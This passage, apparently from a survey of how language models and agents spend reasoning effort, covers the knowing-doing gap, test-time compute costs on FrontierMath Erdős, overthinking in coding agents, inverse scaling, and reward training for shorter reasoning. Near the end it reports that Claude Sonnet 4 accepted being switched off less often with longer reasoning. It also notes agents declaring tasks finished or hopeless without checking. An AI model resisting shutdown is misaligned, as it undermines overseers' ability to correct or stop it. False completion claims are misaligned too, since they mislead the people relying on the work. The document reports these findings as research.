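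The experiments show that the way models store facts is enough to produce the failure, and that better training can repair it without extra steps when the model answers. They do not measure how far a search through memory would get. If the fact about Alice is in the prompt, no such search is necessary, and models are usually much more flexible with facts given there.

### The right reasoning and the wrong action

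Sometimes a model writes out the correct reasoning and then acts against it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this "knowing–doing gap" in Google's Gemma2 models. The models had 50 rounds to collect as much reward as they could by choosing among buttons with different average rewards. The prompt listed their earlier choices and the reward from each.

Always pressing the button with the best reward so far is a poor strategy, because an untested button may be better. A standard method scores each button by its average reward plus a bonus that is larger the less often the player has tried it, then picks the button with the highest score. The models reasoned correctly 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they chose the greedy action, the button with the best reward so far.

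Finding the highest of a few scores takes very little computation, so a lack of computation is a poor explanation for this gap. The models look more like the smoker who has worked out the risks and smokes anyway. Written reasoning did help them try more of the options. When there were ten buttons, the models tried only a quarter of them if they had to answer at once. When they could reason first, the smallest model tried 40% and the two larger ones tried 65%.

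Schmied and colleagues narrowed the gap with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights by rewarding good results. This adds no layers, so the models already had enough to act on their reasoning more often. The experiment does not show why they had not done so before. A model may have learned to write a correct calculation without learning to base its choice on it. The smallest model, for instance, often copied the most frequent action in its prompt.

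These were small models from 2024, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the model and the set-up. *PaperGuide* (2026) used a similar test with three options on Qwen 2.5-7B. The model reasoned correctly in 13.7% of steps and chose accordingly in 41.6% of those, so its main problem was that it got the scores wrong. Extra training on reading research papers raised the two figures to 16.5% and 50.3%.

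The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "knowing–doing gap" for a problem that more computation can fix, in which a model describes a correct algorithm but makes mistakes when carrying it out itself. The remedy is to have the model write the algorithm as a program and let a computer run it. A model that works out the right button and then chooses the wrong one has a different problem, because it has already finished the calculation.

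*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compared a model's beliefs with its choices as it moved through small worlds described in text. The researchers estimated its beliefs from its reports and internal states. In some of its failures, the model had the information it needed. When the researchers gave it the reasoning from a different decision and made it act at once, its action followed that reasoning, so the written text influenced what it did. They say their measurements can show whether a model's actions fit its beliefs, but cannot by themselves identify what caused a particular failure.

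## How well do current AI agents judge how much to reason before acting?

A language model that writes out its reasoning can stop after ten words or ten thousand. The length affects its test-time computation, which is the computation a trained model uses on a particular question. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. An AI agent built on a reasoning model can also run programs and read files, so it has to decide when to stop reasoning and act.

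### Who sets the amount?

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes three ways to use more computation on a question. A model can answer it many times in parallel, with a vote or a check to pick the final answer. It can also revise one answer repeatedly, or adjust the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the question. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), a budget can limit any of these, as well as the depth of a search or the number of times the model uses outside tools.

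Often the user sets the reasoning budget. OpenAI's o-series models offered low, medium and high effort, and users of Anthropic's Claude models could set a maximum number of reasoning tokens. Such settings give only rough control. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found that models wrote more when given a larger budget, but the relationship was modest and not always linear.

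A program called a router can also decide how much computation a question gets, by sending easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a larger one. It has to estimate a question's difficulty before any model has worked on it. The knapsack experiments suggest that this is hard, because the best measure of a problem's difficulty in them required solving the problem first.

Otherwise the model decides how long to reason, within any limit the user has set. It stops where its training has made stopping likely, usually without calculating how much another paragraph of reasoning would help.

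### What more attempts can buy

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an agent has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, three independent attempts raise its chance of success from 33% to 70%, but if it has no chance on any attempt, more attempts don't help. Extra attempts are also useful only if something can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

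Averaged over many problems, the gains from extra computation usually shrink. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so going from 50 attempts to 100 adds about as much as going from one to two. Longer chains of thought also reach a limit. In *s1* (2025), a model solved 57% of the problems on the 2024 AIME with about 7,300 tokens of reasoning, but none of the methods tested kept improving indefinitely. The research organisation Epoch AI made 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems. Its report, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, concludes that another hundred runs would not have uncovered many more solutions. The 70% in the title is an estimate for GPT-5 and its contemporaries, not for later models.

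### Sixty-eight open problems

In August 2026 the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems that Paul Erdős had posed or studied, picking those that seemed most difficult and interesting. An agent has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The axioms already settle each conjecture unless it is independent of them, so the agent lacks little except computation.

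Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Each of five models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Over all its attempts, Astra solved five problems:

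| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but Astra found a way to construct counterexamples.

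The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, of which the 14 successful ones account for about $4,600, or 2%. Most of the rest was spent on problems that Astra never solved, including 172 attempts at 56 problems. An agent that could tell in advance which problems it could solve would have saved nearly all the money.

The agents could not show such judgement, because Epoch AI's set-up kept each one working until it succeeded or reached a limit. It is also not clear that giving up early would have been right. If an attempt has a one in three chance of success, as the record on problems 548 and 571 suggests, two failures in a row happen 44% of the time. Some of the problems Astra failed to solve were also solved soon afterwards. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

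The agents could check how much of their budget was left, but the figure Astra saw was wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so their program used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. When Astra had actually spent $300, the program showed about $160 spent and $140 left. They counted only solutions that actually cost $300 or less, which excluded a disproof of problem 1 that cost $405. But they say Astra paced its work by the figure it saw and might have behaved differently with the right one.

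The limit also had to cover writing each proof in Lean. An OpenAI model had solved a different Erdős problem in 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. An agent could therefore find a correct argument and still run out of money before finishing the Lean proof.

### The price of a token and the price of a solution

Astra costs about twice as much per token as Sol, but it was better value on the 68 problems because Sol used up its budget without solving any. The price per token does not show how many tokens a task will take or how often the model will succeed.

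The cost of a solution also depends on which attempts are included. In the benchmark run, Astra's successful attempts averaged $326. With failed attempts included, the cost was about $10,000 per solution and about $44,000 per problem solved. In August 2026 OpenAI said the tokens needed to find its solutions to ten open problems would cost about $2,000 at Sol's prices, thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That is about $200 a problem, but the wording doesn't make clear whether the total includes failed attempts.

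Even with one model and one price per token, the price of a finished task can vary a great deal. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair:

| Setting | Cost | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | $400 | 21.0% |
| Low effort, best of two attempts | $800 | 27.3% |
| Low effort, best of three attempts | $1,200 | 30.3% |
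| High effort | $1,400 | 29.1% |

Each repair cost about two and a half times as much at high effort as at low effort. Three low-effort attempts did slightly better than one high-effort attempt, but another model had to read the three and choose one, and the table leaves out the cost of that step.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year. A developer's total bill can still rise, because newer models are used for harder tasks and write far more tokens for each.

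### Reasoning instead of looking

Cuadron and colleagues focused on agents that reason about what a program would do when they could just run it. They collected about 4,000 records of 19 models trying to fix software bugs. A language model that was not told whether the fix had worked then scored each record from 0 to 10 for three habits: planning at length without acting, taking several actions without waiting for the results, and declaring a task finished or hopeless without checking. On a sample of 20 records, its scores agreed well with four experts' scores.

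Reasoning models averaged 3.5 on this scale and other models 2.2. Among the reasoning models, success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each additional point. This is a correlation, and part of it may reflect weaker models doing worse at everything, since smaller models also had higher scores.

Cuadron and colleagues call these habits overthinking, but a high score does not mean that a model thought for longer. o1 wrote fewer reasoning tokens at low effort than at high effort, yet scored 2.8 rather than 2.4. Agents with high scores often lacked information rather than computation, and in those cases their mistake was to keep reasoning when they needed to look. An agent can't deduce an error message it hasn't seen, however long it reasons, but it could run the test in seconds.

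Making it easier to act seemed to help. When o1 could use tools in a format it had been trained on, its score fell from 2.4 to 1.05 and its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. The same change added only five points on another benchmark, so the format probably does not explain the whole gain.

### When longer reasoning gives worse answers

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks in which more reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given some irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90% of the time with long reasoning. When the distraction was a piece of code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. The model often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distraction.

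Some models also mistook an easy question for a hard one they recognised. One question was how many rooms there are if, in a room of n people, there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday. Models tended to take this for the birthday problem and start solving that instead. OpenAI's o3 did better when more distractions made the problem harder to recognise.

Gema and colleagues compared reasoning of different lengths in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked models for more or less reasoning. In the natural version, they ranked five answers to the same question by length. The natural version can mislead, because a model that has already gone wrong may write more as a result. With five distractions, for example, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but asking it to reason for longer produced no such fall. R1 therefore probably reasoned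 for longer because it was confused. Claude Opus 4's accuracy declined in both versions, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the decline.

The same caution applies to logic puzzles about working out who lives where from a list of clues. When models chose how long to reason, longer answers were less accurate for most of them, but several models improved when asked to reason more. In the shortest answers, models went through the clues in order, while in the longest they often tried every arrangement and doubted correct deductions.

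In another task, the models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this. A few examples could show the model how much sleep mattered for these students, which it could not have worked out by reasoning alone.

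These tasks were designed to bring out failures, and Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drops is a poor guide to how current models perform.

The length of reasoning can also change answers that are neither right nor wrong. When asked about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it in 60% of its answers with little reasoning and 47% with a lot. OpenAI's o3 accepted it slightly more often with more reasoning, and most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend. Still, a developer who tests a model with only one amount of reasoning could miss such a change.

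### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty could be increased gradually. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, as does the row of lights. The models had to write out every move and could use up to 64,000 tokens.

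On easy puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones, much as people kept searching after they had found the best solution to a knapsack problem. On harder puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Both kinds failed almost every time on puzzles beyond a certain size.

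As the puzzles got harder, the reasoning models at first wrote more, but near the point where they began to fail, they wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on how these models scale their reasoning.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, objected to the tests. Some versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution, but models still got a score of zero for not solving them. In the Tower of Hanoi, some models stopped partway and wrote that the list of moves would be too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints all 32,767 moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

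The objection about the river puzzle is decisive, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms that some versions were impossible to solve. The program is weaker evidence, because Lawsen admits running too few trials for firm statistics, and because the standard solution appears in many programming textbooks, so a model may remember it without being able to work it out.

A shortage of tokens cannot explain most of the failures either. At about 10 tokens a move, the solution for 8 disks takes only 2,550 tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with up to 8 disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens, and also found that the limit was not the main cause.

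Small errors may explain more. If a model gets each token right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself, its list of moves will be perfect about 73% of the time for 5 disks, but only about 8% of the time for 8 disks. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply without any change in how well the model understands the puzzle. Lawsen points out that this calculation assumes a model cannot adapt to its limitations, for example by writing a program instead.

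*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* suggests that the models wrote less on the hardest puzzles because they had implicitly recognised that they could not finish. If so, reducing their effort was sensible. The experiments do not settle this, since nobody showed whether the failed attempts would have succeeded with more reasoning.

### Training models to reason economically

Ordinary training does not reliably teach a model to reason longer on hard questions than on easy ones. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, divided test questions into easy ones, which a model could answer without reasoning, and hard ones. A small Llama model trained to follow instructions wrote an average of 221 tokens on the easy questions and 222 on the hard ones.

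To correct this, they trained models with a reward based on the value of computation. For a question x with the correct answer y, the reward for a chain of thought z is

R = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x) − γ × length(z)

Here p(y | x, z) is the probability that the model gives the correct answer after writing z, and p(y | x) is the probability that it answers correctly without writing z. The last term subtracts γ = 0.1 for every token. In each round of training, the model writes four chains for each question and learns to imitate those with an above-average reward.

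Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering correctly at once. One chain of 20 tokens raises this to 80%, and another of 50 tokens raises it to 95%. Their rewards are 1.4 − 2 = −0.6 and 1.6 − 5 = −3.4, so the model learns from the shorter chain. Writing no chain would have earned a reward of 0, which is better than either, but training compares only the chains the model wrote.

De Sabbata and colleagues compared this with STaR, a method that trains a model on any chain that led to a correct answer. The tests covered science, common sense, mathematics and logic:

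| Method | Accuracy, 3-billion-parameter Llama | Tokens | Accuracy, 8-billion-parameter Llama | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought with examples in the prompt | 34.8% | 262 | 56.4% | 254 |
| STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 61.9% | 215 |
| Reward for economical reasoning | 50.1% | 171 | 63.5% | 146 |

Compared with STaR, the new reward cut token use by 23% in the smaller model and 32% in the larger one. The gains in accuracy were within the margin of error. On a broader test that the training had not covered, the savings were similar. Accuracy on that test was 2.5 points higher for the smaller model and 3.8 points lower for the larger one, both within the margin of error.

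The savings do not always come from better judgement. With the reward, the smaller model's chains were 50% shorter for easy questions than for hard ones, compared with 34% under STaR. In the larger model, the difference was 36% with both methods, so the reward shortened its reasoning overall without making it better at telling easy questions from hard ones. Both models still wrote 70 to 90 tokens on questions they could have answered immediately.

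Other methods penalise length more directly. In 2025 work described by De Sabbata and colleagues, Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette rewarded reasoning models for correct answers to mathematics problems and subtracted a penalty for length. Another method, CoT-Valve, lets the user, rather than the model, choose between long and short chains of reasoning.

A plain per-token penalty can still teach a model something about the value of thinking. Suppose a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and each token subtracts 0.001. A model that maximises its average reward will write another 100 tokens only where they raise its chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. This is the rule from the theory of the value of computation, provided the model can recognise the questions where extra tokens help. The reward used by De Sabbata and colleagues measures the benefit of each reasoning chain more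 finely, but it requires the correct answer, which is available during training but not when the model is in use.

Neither method gives the model an estimate to consult while it reasons, like the one Horvitz's program Protos made before each step. A model trained on these rewards learns only how much to write on questions like those in its training, given the penalty per token its developers chose. This training does not teach it to answer sooner when a question is urgent.

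De Sabbata and colleagues did not test their method on agents. They say an agent's reward would have to penalize tool use as well as tokens. It would probably also have to account for what the agent can learn by using tools, or the training could push the agent to reason about a program when it should run the program.
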